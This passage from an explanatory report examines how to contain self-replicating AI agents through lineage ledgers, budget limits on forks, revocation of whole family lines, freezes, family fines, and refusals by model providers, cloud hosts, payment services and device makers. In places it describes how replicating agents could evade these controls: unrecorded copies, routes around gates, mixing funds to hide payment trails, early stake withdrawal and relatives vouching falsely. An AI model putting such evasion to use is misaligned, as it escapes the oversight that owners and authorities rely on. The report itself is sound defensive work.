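where b̂ is a budget as originally granted and d_p is what the parent has spent. Each fork replaces one allowance with several that add up to no more than it did, so the family's total can't grow however often its members fork.

In Zhu and Wang's design, the ledger also retires the parent in the same step that activates the successors, saving both changes or neither. If it activated the successors first, a crash before it retired the parent could leave all of them able to act. When a single successor replaces an agent, the ledger first reserves the remaining budget and blocks new spending by the old version until the replacement is complete.

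This makes temporary helpers awkward. To give a helper 10 of its 100 units and keep working, a parent would have to split into the helper and a new version of itself with the other 90. The design has no way to merge the branches again, so the continuing agent couldn't collect any units the helper left unspent.

Splitting permissions between children can also be dangerous. In Zhu and Wang's example, one child keeps permission to read sensitive data while its sibling keeps permission to send information outside. Neither can leak the data alone, but together they could. Zhu and Wang therefore have the ledger authorise complete actions, specifying the data, its destination and the purpose. To stop the leak, the system must still recognise the data when the sibling tries to send it, which would be difficult if the first child had summarised it in its own words.

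### Restoring an old version

Developers often restore an earlier version of a program when an update fails. If the restored version also got its old budget back, an agent could use up its budget, return to an earlier version and use it up again.

Zhu and Wang prevent this by separating an agent's files from its authority. The restored version gets a new number in the ledger, needs fresh approval and receives only authority that its immediate predecessor still has. In one of their tests, an agent spent 90 of 100 tokens, and its successor could spend only the remaining 10.

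The ledger keeps a running account for the original grant:

$$c + \sum_{g\ \text{active}} b_g \leq B,$$

where B is the original budget, c is everything the family has ever spent and b_g is what each active agent has left. Retiring an agent doesn't reduce c, so the family can't recover spent money by replacing the agents that spent it.

If the family needs more, someone outside it has to issue a new grant. Every agent in the population must stop before the new grant takes effect, and a separate ceiling on the population's current authority still applies. An agent also can't approve its own successor. The approval has to come from a party the agent doesn't control, and several accounts under the same control don't count as independent. Approvals would be slow if a person had to give each one, since the family of 121 would need at least 120 approvals.

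### What the evaluation covers

Zhu and Wang wrote 32 test cases and decided in advance that 14 should be approved and 18 refused. Twenty-four of the cases involve a change to one agent, such as new code, a different model or altered memory rules. The other eight involve replacement, forks, revocation, restored versions and attempts at self-approval. The prototype decided all 32 correctly, and did so again when the same commands arrived through a message queue.

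They compared it with simplified versions of four other rules:

| Rule | Correct decisions | Main errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accept an agent as long as its session is open | 14 of 32 | Allows all 18 violations |
| Refuse any agent that has changed | 18 of 32 | Blocks all 14 legitimate requests |
| Revoke authority along the chain of delegation | 23 of 32 | Misses sibling copying, overlapping versions and restored budgets, among others |
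| Check each successor separately against a fixed limit | 29 of 32 | Misses sibling copying and two violations involving inherited authority |
| Zhu and Wang's design | 32 of 32 | None |

Separate checks scored 29, close to the full design's perfect score, mainly because most of the cases involve only one changed agent. The three errors concern what happens when agents reproduce. The perfect score is also weaker evidence than it seems, because Zhu and Wang wrote both the rules and the cases.

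They also stopped the program at 16 points while it was saving a replacement. It recovered to the complete earlier state 12 times and the complete later state four times, so the old and new versions were never active together. In 32 tests with two competing successors, exactly one took over each time. The tests varied the order of the commands but ran them one at a time on a single machine, so they don't show how a ledger spread across many computers would behave if the network failed.

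A separate checking program accepted all 64 records of the original decisions and rejected 28 altered ones, even though Zhu and Wang had recalculated the outer fingerprints so the changes wouldn't be obvious.

Finally, Zhu and Wang connected the prototype to two public agent systems, OurArk and the Darwin Gödel Machine. The OurArk test created a descendant with 176 inherited files, 162 of them altered, and restarted it as a new process. For the Darwin Gödel Machine, they used the system's own editing tool to make one change they had chosen beforehand. In both cases, the ledger transferred authority to the descendant and rejected the parent's next request. These tests show that the design can work with real agent software, but they did not test it on an evolving population, since Zhu and Wang did not run the Darwin Gödel Machine's evolutionary process. Neither system uses the ledger in its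 normal operation.

### Every governed action has to pass a gate

Zhu and Wang prove that authority never grows through forks, that restored versions don't regain spent rights and that no agent can approve itself. They start from a valid ledger and show that each permitted step keeps it valid, so any sequence of permitted steps does too. The proofs depend on ten assumptions. The most important is that every governed action passes through a gate, a check outside the agent that consults the ledger before the action takes effect.

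A gate is easiest to build for on-chain money, because a smart contract can hold the money and block its release. Many other actions are harder to control. An agent with control of an ordinary computer may be able to start a program, copy files or send a message without going through any ledger. It might also reproduce onto a blockchain that doesn't apply the rules, as Mekaoui acknowledges. The proofs don't cover anything an agent does through a route that avoids the gate.

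A signed limit can't replace the gate, because two machines holding the same signed permission to spend 100 euros might each allow a separate payment of 100. *EP Bounded Capabilities* (2026), an individual Internet-Draft, therefore combines the signature with a shared, permanent record of what the agent has already reserved and spent. ERC-8312 keeps a record of spending but doesn't control the money, so it has to rely on other software to make agents use it.

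The gate also has to check at the right moment. A developer asked Mekaoui about ERC-4337, an Ethereum system that checks a whole batch of operations before carrying out any of them. If an early operation in the batch freezes an agent's mandate, a later one by that agent can still go through because it passed its check before the freeze. Two payments of 60 euros could also each pass a check against a balance of 100 euros. The gate can prevent both problems by checking the mandate again as it carries out each operation.

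Gates can be faulty. Mekaoui built one that required a signed opinion from an outside reviewer, but an early version checked only the signature, not whether the reviewer had approved the action. It would have carried out a payment that the reviewer had rejected. Mekaoui found and fixed the fault, but it shows that a gate can appear to work without enforcing the reviewer's decision.

Zhu and Wang also assume that the ledger records every agent's parent, that nobody can rewrite its history, and that its description of each action includes everything the rules depend on. Nobody may be able to impersonate an agent or an approver, which their prototype doesn't verify because it has no public-key signatures. The proofs further assume that the ledger accepts a transfer only if the result stays within the limits, which is close to the conclusion itself. They are therefore best read as showing that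 the rules are consistent with one another, and an operator would still have to show that a real system follows them.

If the gate works, unrecorded children weaken budgets less than they weaken lineage records. A child with no entry in the ledger has no authority to spend. If it uses its parent's key, the gate charges its payments to the parent's allowance, so ten hidden copies of an agent with 100 units still have only 100 units between them. They can still do anything that doesn't go through the gate.

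### Children of two parents

In Zhu and Wang's model, each child gets its authority from exactly one parent. Other designs, such as Progenly, the service that combines two agents' memories into a new agent, allow more than one parent. A rule for such children has to specify how to combine the parents' permissions.

A child agent that receives every permission either parent has may be able to do things neither parent could. If one parent can read customer records and the other can email people outside the company, the child can email the records to a stranger. A child that receives only the permissions its parents share could neither read the records nor email outsiders. Allowing only shared permissions extends ERC-8370's principle that a child must fit inside its parent's limits, but it might make the child useless for the work the two agents were combined to do.

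Budgets need a different rule, because two parents with the same spending permission may not have money to spare. If one has 60 euros left and the other 40, they could give the child 25 and 15. The child would then have 40 and the parents 35 and 25, so the family's total would still be 100. Giving the child 40 euros without reducing the parents' budgets would raise the total to 140.

Zhu and Wang's model can partly accommodate a child with two parents because it separates authority from inherited material. The child could receive all its authority from one parent and use code or memories from the other, which a record could list as a source parent. This keeps the budget simple, but the source parent may have passed on a harmful habit, and a lineage cut aimed at that parent's family wouldn't reach the child. If the child needs permissions from both parents, someone outside the family has to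 issue a new grant.

A limit on family size can allow far more offspring if it applies to each pair of agents rather than to each agent. Ten agents can form 45 different pairs, so if each pair may have three children, the next generation can contain 135 agents. If each agent may take part in only three births, the maximum is 15, because every birth counts toward the limits of two parents.

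## Cutting off or fining a whole family line

Limits on spending and family size cap the harm a family of agents can do. But if one agent proves dangerous, its owner will want to withdraw its authority entirely, and its descendants may have inherited whatever made it dangerous. A lineage cut revokes the authority of an agent and all its descendants. Where agents have to lock up deposits, a system could also fine the whole family for one member's offence. Blocking and fining need different justifications, because a block prevents future harm directly, while a fine works mostly by changing somebody's decision.

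### One entry that blocks a branch

Zhu and Wang give an exact rule for blocking. In their ledger, each agent's record contains an identifier for the original grant of authority, one for every ancestor and one for the agent itself. A child's set is therefore its parent's set plus one new identifier:

$$A_g = A_{\text{par}(g)} \cup \{a_g\}.$$

The ledger also keeps a permanent list of revoked identifiers, which can only grow. The gate refuses an agent unless

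$$A_g \cap \text{Cut} = \varnothing,$$

which means that the agent's set and the list have nothing in common. An agent can't hide an ancestor by shortening its set, because the gate reads the set from the ledger, and the agent's own identifier is calculated from it. The sets also stay small. With 32 bytes per identifier, an agent 100 generations below the original would need about 3 KB.

For example, a company issues a grant, R, to agent A, which splits into B and C. B later splits into D and E, and an update turns D into F. Agents retire when their successors take over, so only C, E and F still have authority. Investigators then discover that B had added an instruction to send customer data to an outside address, and they put B's identifier on the list.

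| Agent | Identifiers in its record | Before the cut | After the cut |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| C | R, A, C | Working | Working |
| E | R, A, B, E | Working | Refused |
| F | R, A, B, D, F | Offline | Refused when it next tries to act |

F is on a laptop with no internet connection when the investigators cut off B's line on Monday, so no warning can reach it. On Thursday it reconnects and tries to make a payment, using a record that was valid the last time it checked. The gate finds B on the current list and refuses the payment. It would also refuse to let F split into new agents. If F had split just before the cutoff, the new agents would have inherited B's identifier, so the gate would refuse them too.

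An agent therefore can't escape a cutoff by making more copies of itself. This is a great advantage over taking down copies one at a time. In the earlier example of a population that doubled every 17 hours, a surviving line had about 2,200 copies after a week, and one entry on the list would remove the authority of all of them.

But the cut doesn't stop any process. F is still running on the laptop, where it can read files, talk to other agents and do anything else that doesn't pass through the gate. If it pays for a rented server through the gate, it will lose the server when the rent runs out, but on a stolen machine it may carry on indefinitely. A cut slows a population's growth only if the copies need the gate to survive or reproduce.

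Cutting off a family line also doesn't undo actions the gate has already approved. A payment approved a second before the cut still counts as authorised, even if the money arrives later. Refusals at the gate don't show how many descendants are left. Zhu and Wang require a complete account of the family before anyone can claim that every descendant has stopped or received new authority.

Their gate checks the list in the same step as it approves an action. If a system with many gates gave each its own copy of the list, a gate that updated its copy once an hour could accept a revoked agent for up to an hour. Alternatively, the system could give agents credentials that expire after a few minutes unless someone outside the family renews them. Descendants would then lose their authority even if a gate couldn't reach the list. However, a fault in the renewal service would also stop every innocent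 agent that depended on it.

### How much of the family to cut

Cutting closer to the original agent blocks more of its family. An example is the earlier family of 121, which has three children per agent and four generations below the original.

| Where the cut falls | Agents blocked |
| --- | --- |
| The original agent | 121 |
| One of its children | 40 |
| One of its grandchildren | 13 |
| One of its great-grandchildren | 4 |
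| An agent in the last generation | 1 |

If a fault first appeared in a grandchild and all its descendants inherited it, blocking that grandchild and its descendants would stop all 13 faulty agents. Starting the block one level too high would also stop 27 healthy agents, while starting it one level too low would leave nine faulty agents running.

Zhu and Wang treat every change to an agent's code as a new agent, which makes cuts more precise. If an agent's third version introduced a fault, investigators can cut off that version and spare the branches that split off from earlier ones. They still have to find the faulty version, and cutting it off won't stop unrelated agents that copied its code.

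When investigators don't know where a fault began, it seems sensible to block a large part of the family and later restore the healthy members. Zhu and Wang's cut is poorly suited to this because nobody can reverse it. A blocked agent's software can return only under a new grant, which requires every other agent in the population to stop first. In the example, E could not return while C was still working, even if investigators found nothing wrong with E.

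COAI Research makes the opposite choice in its Agent Registry. A suspended parent can't register more children, but its existing children remain active unless a regulator suspends them separately. COAI Research reasons that a child may be working correctly even if its parent isn't. It may add cascading suspension later, though it says this raises "complex questions about proportionality and fairness". The current rule protects children that work correctly, but a regulator would have to issue 40 suspensions to block a branch of 40 agents, and some of those agents might do harm before they are suspended.

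In *L3M* (2026), a preprint about software that runs self-improving agents, retiring an agent also retires all its descendants. Each child's name sits under its parent's, like a file in a folder, so the parent can look up its whole branch at once. In an individual Internet-Draft by Sato, revocation also cascades to descendants. The triggers include exceeding an agent's scope, failing to respond and scheduled rotation, and the last two don't imply misconduct. A system therefore needs a way to retire an agent without cutting off its descendants. Zhu and Wang separate the two. In their example, B had already retired, and its descendants worked normally until B's identifier went on the list.

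### Freezing a family

A freeze is a temporary alternative. *A map of the agent-mandate ERCs* lists a freeze among the features of ERC-8226, but each of that standard's mandates covers a single agent. In *ERC-8370*, when a guardian outside the family freezes one agent, its descendants can no longer act either, because the contract checks all their ancestors. The generation counter keeps this check short by limiting the number of ancestors.

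A guardian can freeze a suspicious family before investigating it. To release only the innocent members, the guardian would have to freeze each guilty member individually and then lift the freeze on the family's common ancestor. If it lifted that freeze first, the guilty members would briefly regain their authority.

This makes the guardian's key extremely valuable. Mekaoui says that a compromised guardian key is "total control". A thief might unfreeze a dangerous agent, or freeze all of a company's agents and demand a ransom. Mekaoui recommends splitting the power between several keys, so that a set number of holders must agree, but the prototype has a single guardian key.

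If a thief had a 5 per cent chance of stealing each of five keys in a year, and the thefts were independent, the chance of getting at least three would be about 0.1 per cent. But if freezing an agent required three signatures, the agent could keep working while the holders were asleep or on holiday. It might be better to let any one holder freeze a family for a short time and require three to unfreeze it. A thief with one key could then interrupt the family's work, but couldn't release an agent that the others had stopped.

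### How large a fine has to be

Slashing an agent's stake, or deposit, is meant to make offences unprofitable. Let g be the gain from an offence, p the chance that somebody detects it, and S the stake that the offender loses if they do. If the offender keeps the gain either way, its expected profit is

$$g - pS,$$

which is negative when

$$S > \frac{g}{p}.$$

An offence that brings in 1,000 dollars and has a one in five chance of detection therefore requires a stake of more than 5,000 dollars (1,000 / 0.2). If the authorities also recovered the gain whenever they caught the offender, a stake of just over 4,000 dollars would be enough.

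This calculation assumes that honest agents never lose their stakes, but in Qazi's model honest providers sometimes do. If honest agents have a 2 per cent chance of losing theirs, the offence raises the risk by only 18 percentage points, and the stake must exceed 1,000 / 0.18, or about 5,560 dollars.

Few agents could afford a stake of 5,000 dollars. An agent that makes a profit of 5 dollars a day would take nearly three years to save that much. One alternative is to count its relatives' stakes as well. For example, suppose a parent has ten children, each with a stake of 500 dollars, and one of the children is considering an offence with a one in five chance of detection.

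| Who pays the fine | Money at risk | Gain that the fine could deter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The child alone | $500 | Less than $100 |
| The child and its parent | $1,000 | Less than $200 |
| All 11 members | $5,500 | Less than $1,100 |

The family reaches the necessary 5,000 dollars only if every member is liable. Ten members that did nothing wrong would then pay 5,000 of the 5,500 dollars.

No published or deployed scheme appears to slash the stakes of an agent's descendants. Arguments for or against doing so therefore have to rely on indirect evidence from validator slashing and from schemes that make other parties share the cost of an agent's misconduct.

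The table also overstates how well a family fine would work, because it assumes that whoever decides to commit the offence cares about the whole loss. An owner who controls all 11 wallets would, but that owner could just as well post a single deposit of 5,500 dollars, and the agents' descent would not matter. A child that controls its own wallet and cares only about its own money still has only 500 dollars to lose. If it instead values each dollar of its relatives' money at a fraction r of its own, the fine is equivalent to losing 500 + 5,000r dollars of its own money, which exceeds 5,000 only if r is above 0.9. Copies of one model may cooperate closely, but it would be risky to rely on them caring that much about one another.

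A family can also lose its stakes only once, so one fine has to cover any number of simultaneous offences. If two members each commit the offence, they gain 2,000 dollars. If their chances of detection are independent, the chance of catching at least one of them is 36 per cent, so the expected fine is 1,980 dollars and the two offences are slightly profitable. If all 11 members offend, they gain 11,000 dollars and expect to lose only about 5,000. To deter this, each would need a stake of about 1,100 dollars instead of 500.

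### Fining ancestors

A fine on ancestors could encourage them to create offspring more carefully. For example, a parent might spend 10 dollars on tests that reduce the chance that its child commits an offence from 5 to 1 per cent. If the chance of detection is one in five and the parent is liable for 500 dollars, the tests reduce its expected fine by 0.04 × 0.2 × 500 = 4 dollars, which is less than they cost. If the parent is liable for 5,000 dollars, the reduction is 40 dollars and the tests are worthwhile.

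Liability would also make reproduction more expensive. If expected fines doubled the cost of creating a child, an agent could afford half as many, which would slow the population's growth as much as blocking half of all births. This would help with containment, but it would also discourage people from using harmless helper agents.

A distant ancestor has little influence over what its descendants become, so one compromise would be to halve the liability with each generation. The offender would pay 500 dollars, its parent 250, its grandparent 125 and so on, so the total would stay below 1,000 dollars. But such a small total would deter only minor offences. In Zhu and Wang's design, a parent's stake would also have to stay locked after the parent retires.

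*RAILS* (2026), a preprint about settling transactions between agents, would lower an agent's reputation instead. In one example, an agent hires a broker agent, which hires a carrier agent that agrees to fees above the original agent's limit. Each agent's record reflects its own performance and its choices about whom it delegated to and on what terms, so the broker's reputation may fall if it chooses a bad carrier. This example involves business relationships, but the same reasoning applies to a parent agent, which chooses what its child inherits.

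### Fining descendants

Fines on descendants are the hardest to justify, because a child usually can't prevent its parent's offence and may not have existed at the time. Such fines could still serve two purposes.

One reason to fine a whole family line is to stop an offender from hiding money in its offspring's wallets. A narrower rule that recovers only the stolen money can do this more fairly. If a parent gives its child 300 stolen dollars and the child earns another 200 honestly, the authorities can take back the 300 and leave the 200.

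The other purpose of fining a family line is to deter an agent that prioritizes spreading over its own money. But cutting off the line threatens the agent's offspring more directly, because they lose their authority even if they have no money.

An owner can also block every agent that may have inherited dangerous code without blaming any of them, just as a carmaker can recall every car with faulty brakes without accusing the drivers. Fining the agents wouldn't repair them. It therefore seems right to block agents by descent when there is evidence of an inherited fault, and to fine only those who could have prevented the offence.

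People ultimately pay the fines, and a parent agent and its child may have different owners. Someone who bought a child agent could lose 500 dollars because of a parent they never controlled. The penalty would be fairer if buyers knew about the liability in advance and could inspect the other agents in the family line, but they still might be unable to stop them from misbehaving.

### Letting outsiders share the risk

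Another option is to make volunteers liable instead of relatives. According to Staking Rewards' industry events site, a platform called EigenLayer lets Ethereum validators put their own stakes behind AI agents. The validators lose money if an agent fails to meet its commitments. This is fairer than liability based on descent, because validators choose the risk and can refuse to back a careless agent. But Staking Rewards notes that EigenLayer's public documents don't define its slashing parameters, and asks what would trigger a fine, how much it would cover and who would decide.

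*AgentCity* (2026), a preprint about governing economies of agents, describes a pool that agents can pay into to share the risk of slashing. Membership depends on contributions, not descent. A pool protects an agent from ruin by a single mistake, but it can weaken deterrence. If ten members split a $5,000 fine equally, the offender pays only $500. To restore deterrence, the pool would have to charge careless members more or expel them.

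### Wrong accusations

A collective fine multiplies the cost of a false accusation because every member of the family pays. If each of 11 agents has an independent 2 per cent chance of being falsely accused in a year, the chance that at least one of them is falsely accused is about 20 per cent. With a fine of 500 dollars per agent, each agent's expected yearly loss from false accusations rises from 10 dollars under individual fines to about 100 dollars under family fines.

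*Too Late to Slash* (Chung and Liu-Zhang, 2026), a preprint about the limits of slashing, describes operational errors as a common cause of fines for validators. One example is running several copies of a validator's software with the same key. The copies may then sign conflicting blocks, which looks exactly like an attack. Agents that copy themselves seem especially likely to make this mistake. If an owner restored a backup without noticing that the original was still running, a family fine could take 11 deposits for one error.

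A competitor could exploit this by hijacking one child with a stake of 500 dollars and making it break a rule, which would cost the family 5,500 dollars. The weakest member would become a more attractive target as the family grew larger and richer.

### Who judges the evidence?

Chung and Liu-Zhang distinguish algorithmic slashing, in which software imposes a penalty based on evidence anyone can verify, from social slashing, in which a vote, a court or some other outside authority decides. Most offences by agents would probably need social slashing, because software usually can't recognise fraud.

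The judge has to be independent of the accused. The gate in Mekaoui's prototype rejects any verdict an agent has signed about itself, and accepts only judges on a list the guardian controls. In the early tests, however, Mekaoui had created and approved the judge, and acknowledged that this made the same person both judge and a party to the case. Mekaoui also argues that an auditor should come from outside the agent's family, because related agents are likely to share blind spots.

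Relying on a network's members to report honestly can also fail. Filecoin, a storage network, slashes deposits after failed proofs of storage, and Helium, a wireless network, has its devices verify one another's coverage. Qazi writes that both have suffered substantial attacks in which providers faked their locations or bought their own services. An agent's relatives could similarly vouch for it falsely.

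Even a perfect enforcement system can penalise an agent on the basis of a mistaken judgement. Zhu and Wang prove that their ledger carries out revocations correctly, but they don't claim that the judgements behind them are correct. The standard of evidence should therefore depend on how easily a mistake can be repaired. A strong suspicion may justify a short freeze, but a fine or a permanent cut should wait until the accused agent's owner has had a chance to reply.

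### Stakes that disappear before the fine

An offender may also withdraw its deposit before anyone discovers the offence. Systems with slashing usually try to prevent this by delaying withdrawals. In Qazi's model, for example, the deposit stays locked for a set time after the provider asks for it back.

The delay has to be long compared with the time that detection takes. Suppose the offender asks for its stake back immediately, and that offences which come to light do so after 30 days on average, at random times. With a lock of L days, the required stake becomes

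$$S > \frac{g}{p\,(1 - e^{-L/30})}.$$

For the offence worth 1,000 dollars with a one in five chance of eventual detection, this gives:

| Lock after a withdrawal request | Stake needed |
| --- | --- |
| 7 days | $24,000 |
| 30 days | $7,900 |
| 90 days | $5,300 |

A longer lock is more effective, but it also ties up the money of honest agents that want to stop working.

Chung and Liu-Zhang describe a more sophisticated way for offenders to escape a fine, by controlling the system that would impose it. Validators who are willing to attack first register with a smart contract. Registering is not punishable, so if too few register by the deadline, they call off the attack and lose nothing. If enough do, they sign conflicting blocks, refuse to include any transaction that would slash them, and withdraw their stakes. Any gain, however small, can make joining worthwhile, because the participants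 do not expect to pay the fine. Chung and Liu-Zhang acknowledge that their construction is idealised and needs a very large coalition. Their model also leaves out the possibility that the attack lowers the value of the validators' own coins.

This attack probably wouldn't work for most families of agents, since they wouldn't control the blockchain that held their stakes. It would matter if a family ran enough of the validators, or if its members could vote on their own penalties. Withdrawing the stake early is simpler, and works for agents just as it does for validators.

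### Agents with nothing to lose

A fine can't take more than an agent has. If an agent's wallet contains 20 dollars, a penalty of 5,000 dollars is no more of a deterrent than one of 20. Even losing all its money may not deter an agent that is about to run out anyway, or one whose owner only wants to cause damage.

Fines can still work on an agent that doesn't mind losing tokens, by excluding it. *BE-CTDE* (Huang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied simulated agents that learn together to find paths without colliding. Its system compares each agent's movements with those recommended by a shared policy, and takes tokens from agents that deviate too much. An agent with fewer tokens has less influence on later training, and one whose balance falls too low has none. The simulated attackers wanted to disrupt the group rather than earn tokens, so the system had to work even if they didn't mind the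 fines. It reduced collisions by up to 43 per cent compared with conventional slashing.

Exclusion through fines can be slow, though. If an agent with a stake of 500 dollars loses 100 dollars each time it is caught, and it is caught for one offence in five, it will commit 25 offences on average before its stake is gone. That might be acceptable for bad driving in a simulation but not for theft, where an immediate freeze would be better. Huang and colleagues also point out that exclusion from training doesn't physically remove an agent, so it can still block other agents' paths. Their threat model leaves out attackers who create false identities, so it doesn't cover an excluded agent that comes back under a new name.

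### Splitting up to avoid a fine

False identities are a known problem in restaking, where validators pledge the same stake to several services at once. *On Sybil-proofness in Restaking Networks* (Chitra, Penna and Schneider, 2025) gives the example of an attacker who has 200 ETH (Ethereum's currency) but needs only 100 for an attack. Under one identity the attacker risks all 200, but splitting the stake between two identities and attacking with one reduces the amount at risk to 100.

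A different rule could fine each attacking identity its own stake minus the attackers' surplus, which is the combined stake they commit beyond what the attack needs. If an attack needs 150 ETH and a single identity commits 200, the surplus is 50 and the fine is 150. Keeping 50 out of the attack no longer helps, because the fine would still be 150. But if the attacker splits the 200 equally between two identities and attacks with both, each pays 100 − 50 = 50, for a total of 100. Fining every attacking identity the same percentage of its stake removes the benefit of this split, but attackers can still sometimes gain by keeping some of their stake out of the attack. Chitra and colleagues prove that no slashing rule can prevent both splitting stake among attacking identities and keeping some of it out of the attack.

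The rules they study depend on how much each identity has staked and where, not on who owns it. A reliable family record might reveal which identities belong together, and a fine on the whole family would then take the same 200 ETH however the attacker divided it. This is the best argument for family fines, but it is an inference from validators to agents and works only if the record is complete.

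### Why family fines encourage secrecy

Family fines give agents a reason to leave relatives out of the record. An owner with 11 agents could register them as unrelated, and each would then risk only its own 500 dollars. Mekaoui recognises a similar weakness in a milder proposal, which would give less weight to the opinions of related agents. That proposal can cover only the relationships that agents declare, so a child that hides its parent escapes the penalty.

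Relatives would also have less reason to report one another. Under a family fine, a member that reports an offence is certain to lose its 500 dollars. If it keeps quiet, it has a one in five chance of losing the money, an expected loss of 100 dollars. Chung and Liu-Zhang's attackers use the same principle to stop members of their coalition from betraying one another. Each member pays a deposit that it forfeits if anyone in the coalition is slashed, which cancels out the reward for reporting. A family fine could unintentionally have the same effect. Exempting the first member to report an offence would help, although a family might then sacrifice one member to save another's stake.

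A separate penalty for hiding children would have to be large. Suppose a recorded child has a 2 per cent chance of a fine each year and the whole family has 5,500 dollars at stake. Recording the child then adds up to 110 dollars to the family's expected yearly loss. If a hidden child has a 10 per cent chance of being discovered within the year, the penalty for hiding it might have to exceed 1,100 dollars, more than twice what any member has staked. If only the offender paid, recording the child would add 10 dollars to the expected loss, and a penalty of a little over 100 dollars would be enough.

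Rewards for registering could make up some of the difference. A parent might accept the extra liability if recorded children could get customers, hosting or payment services that unrecorded ones could not. These benefits would have to be worth more than $110 a year per child under the family fine, compared with $10 under individual fines.

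## Agents that never register, and who can still stop them

Rewards for registering might persuade an owner who needs customers and ordinary services. They offer nothing to an agent that copies itself without permission, because registering would only help investigators find it. The main objection to lineage schemes is that such an agent can start a copy without recording it. A lineage cut removes authority only from agents whose records contain the revoked ancestor, so cutting off even a thousand registered relatives would not slow an unregistered line.

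Mekaoui admits that agents could reproduce onto an ungoverned blockchain, but replies in the forum discussion of *ERC-8370* that this would give them no new capability, because no compliant gate will accept their actions. Every supplier an agent needs could likewise refuse any agent without a valid record. Unlike a blocklist, this would also keep out unregistered agents that nobody has yet identified as dangerous.

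A rule like this would probably turn away most honest agents today, because Ethereum's registry had only about 10,000 agents in April. An unregistered agent could also apply as a person, using an account that somebody opened for it or that it stole, so suppliers would have to check whether their customers are human. Qu and colleagues suggest such checks for sensitive services, along with extra costs for fully automated customers and monitoring for unusual automated purchasing.

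### Refusal as a price

An agent needs only one willing supplier of each kind. If 99 of 100 hosts turn it away, it can rent from the last one. Refusal can still work if the remaining suppliers charge more.

Suppose an agent earns 24 dollars a day and spends 12 on hosting and 7 on its model. Its profit of 5 dollars a day pays for a 50-dollar copy every ten days, so if it lasts 30 days it leaves three copies. If the only hosts that still accept it charge 30 per cent more, its profit falls to 1.40 dollars a day. In 30 days it saves 42 dollars, too little for even one copy, and its line dies out. So not every supplier has to refuse such agents, as long as those that accept them charge enough.

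This reasoning doesn't apply to an agent that steals what it needs. The table compares three kinds of replicator.

| Who could act | Agent that rents its model and machine | Agent with its own weights on hijacked machines | Agent in sealed hardware, paid in cryptocurrency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model provider | Can close its account | Can't reach it | Can close its account, unless it runs an open model |
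| Cloud host | Can switch off its machine | Can remove it only from the host's own machines | Can switch off its machine but can't look inside |
| Payment service | Can freeze its account | Has little to freeze | Can freeze some of its money |
| Device maker | Has little influence | Can repair the flaw that let it in | Can stop vouching for the sealed chip |
| Network defender | Sees little unusual traffic | Can notice large transfers | Sees mostly encrypted traffic |

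Anthropic says no fully autonomous rogue replicator exists today, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic warns small AI models may soon self-replicate on smart home devices*. So nobody has tested these powers against one, though suppliers already use most of them against human criminals.

### Model providers

A company that sells access to a model receives everything an agent sends to that model. In *The rise of Moltbook suggests viral AI prompts may be the next big security threat*, Edwards (2026) explains that the companies behind Claude and GPT can see OpenClaw agents' instructions, tool use and request timing. The companies could look for requests at regular intervals, frequent contact with outside services or activity involving digital wallets, and then cancel the API keys of suspicious accounts.

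Model providers might also spot relatives that have no lineage record. When an agent copies only its files, the copy sends the model much of the same text as its parent did, so a provider could search for accounts with nearly identical instructions. This would work less well for offspring that rewrite their instructions, and it would also flag thousands of unrelated people who use the same public template.

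Such mistakes matter because replicators would be rare among a provider's customers. Suppose a million accounts run agents and 100 of those accounts belong to replicators. A filter that catches 95 per cent of the replicators and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others would flag 95 replicator accounts and about 10,000 ordinary ones. A provider could investigate the flagged accounts but couldn't reasonably close them all. Edwards notes that a general crackdown would partly collapse the OpenClaw network but could alienate some of the providers' most enthusiastic customers.

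Providers act against known abuse. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes how the company disrupted several hacking operations and, where appropriate, shared what it learned with authorities and other companies. One of the hackers had used stolen keys, so the company can detect misuse even when the account belongs to somebody else. But that hacker had already attacked several victims, and a replicator with a similar head start could have made copies that use other accounts.

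An agent can buy access to a language model through a reseller instead of from the company that runs the model. Qu and colleagues list resellers, such as OpenRouter, that accept cryptocurrency. The company may then see only the reseller's account, and would need the reseller's help to single out one agent.

### Cloud hosts

A host knows who pays for a machine, how much processing power it uses and how much data it sends. The host usually doesn't read its customers' files, but it can switch off the machine and delete the files, which removes any copy running there.

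This power may already matter more than it seems, because the models in AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* had trouble keeping access to the machines they obtained. Hosts can't count on this weakness lasting.

Hosts could make replication harder by checking the identity of new customers and looking for accounts that open further accounts. For example, if ten new customers install the same software within an hour and pay from related wallets, a person could review the accounts before their machines start. Legitimate companies also start many machines at once, but they can usually explain why.

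An agent can avoid strict hosts by renting from one in another country or one that doesn't vet its customers. That host then becomes valuable to investigators, because if 500 copies gather at the one company that accepts them, a single court order could remove them all. An agent that runs its own weights on hijacked household devices has no hosting company that a court could order to remove it.

### Payment services

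Banks and card companies require an identity, which an agent doesn't have. Qu and colleagues therefore expect self-sovereign agents to rely on cryptocurrency. Nobody can disable a cryptocurrency wallet through the blockchain's ordinary rules.

The money in the wallet may be easier to reach. Many payments use stablecoins, tokens meant to keep the value of an ordinary currency, and the company that issues a stablecoin can often freeze the tokens at a particular address. Hu and Fangting (2026), in *Agent Inheritance Protocol*, expect control of ownerless agents to move to such companies. They also mention two other kinds of service. The websites through which people reach blockchain services could stop listing an agent, and "oracles", which supply smart contracts with outside information, could refuse to serve it.

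Payments on a public ledger can also reveal an agent's copies. If a parent sends each new copy 50 dollars to start with, investigators who find the parent's wallet can follow those payments to the copies, so the payments become an unintended lineage record. The agent could break the trail by mixing its money with other people's or by having its customers pay the copy directly, though both would take extra work.

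An agent can also hold bitcoin or ether, which no issuer can freeze. It then needs suppliers that accept those currencies or an exchange that will convert them. Qu and colleagues describe emerging systems that let software authorise its own payments, such as x402 and Google's AP2. If merchants rely on such systems, the systems' operators could require a lineage record before approving a payment. Payment controls would not stop a replicator that runs on stolen machines and doesn't need to buy anything.

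### Device makers

Device makers matter most against replicators that cloud hosts and payment services can't reach. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* reports that Anthropic wants systems strengthened to make spreading harder. A maker can give each device its own password, close network ports that owners don't need, and install updates automatically. It may also know which of its devices still run vulnerable software.

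A partial repair can slow a replicator without stopping it. The slowest household replicator in the earlier estimates, with copies that last 30 days on average, has an R of 4.3. An update that blocked 60 per cent of births would lower R to about 1.7, so the population would still grow.

The devices that most need updates may be the least likely to get them. Zhou and Freeman tested off-brand television boxes, whose makers earn little from each sale and may stop supporting a box long before its owner stops using it. A government could require makers to provide updates for a minimum period, but this would not fix the boxes people already own. Shops and internet companies might have to help with those.

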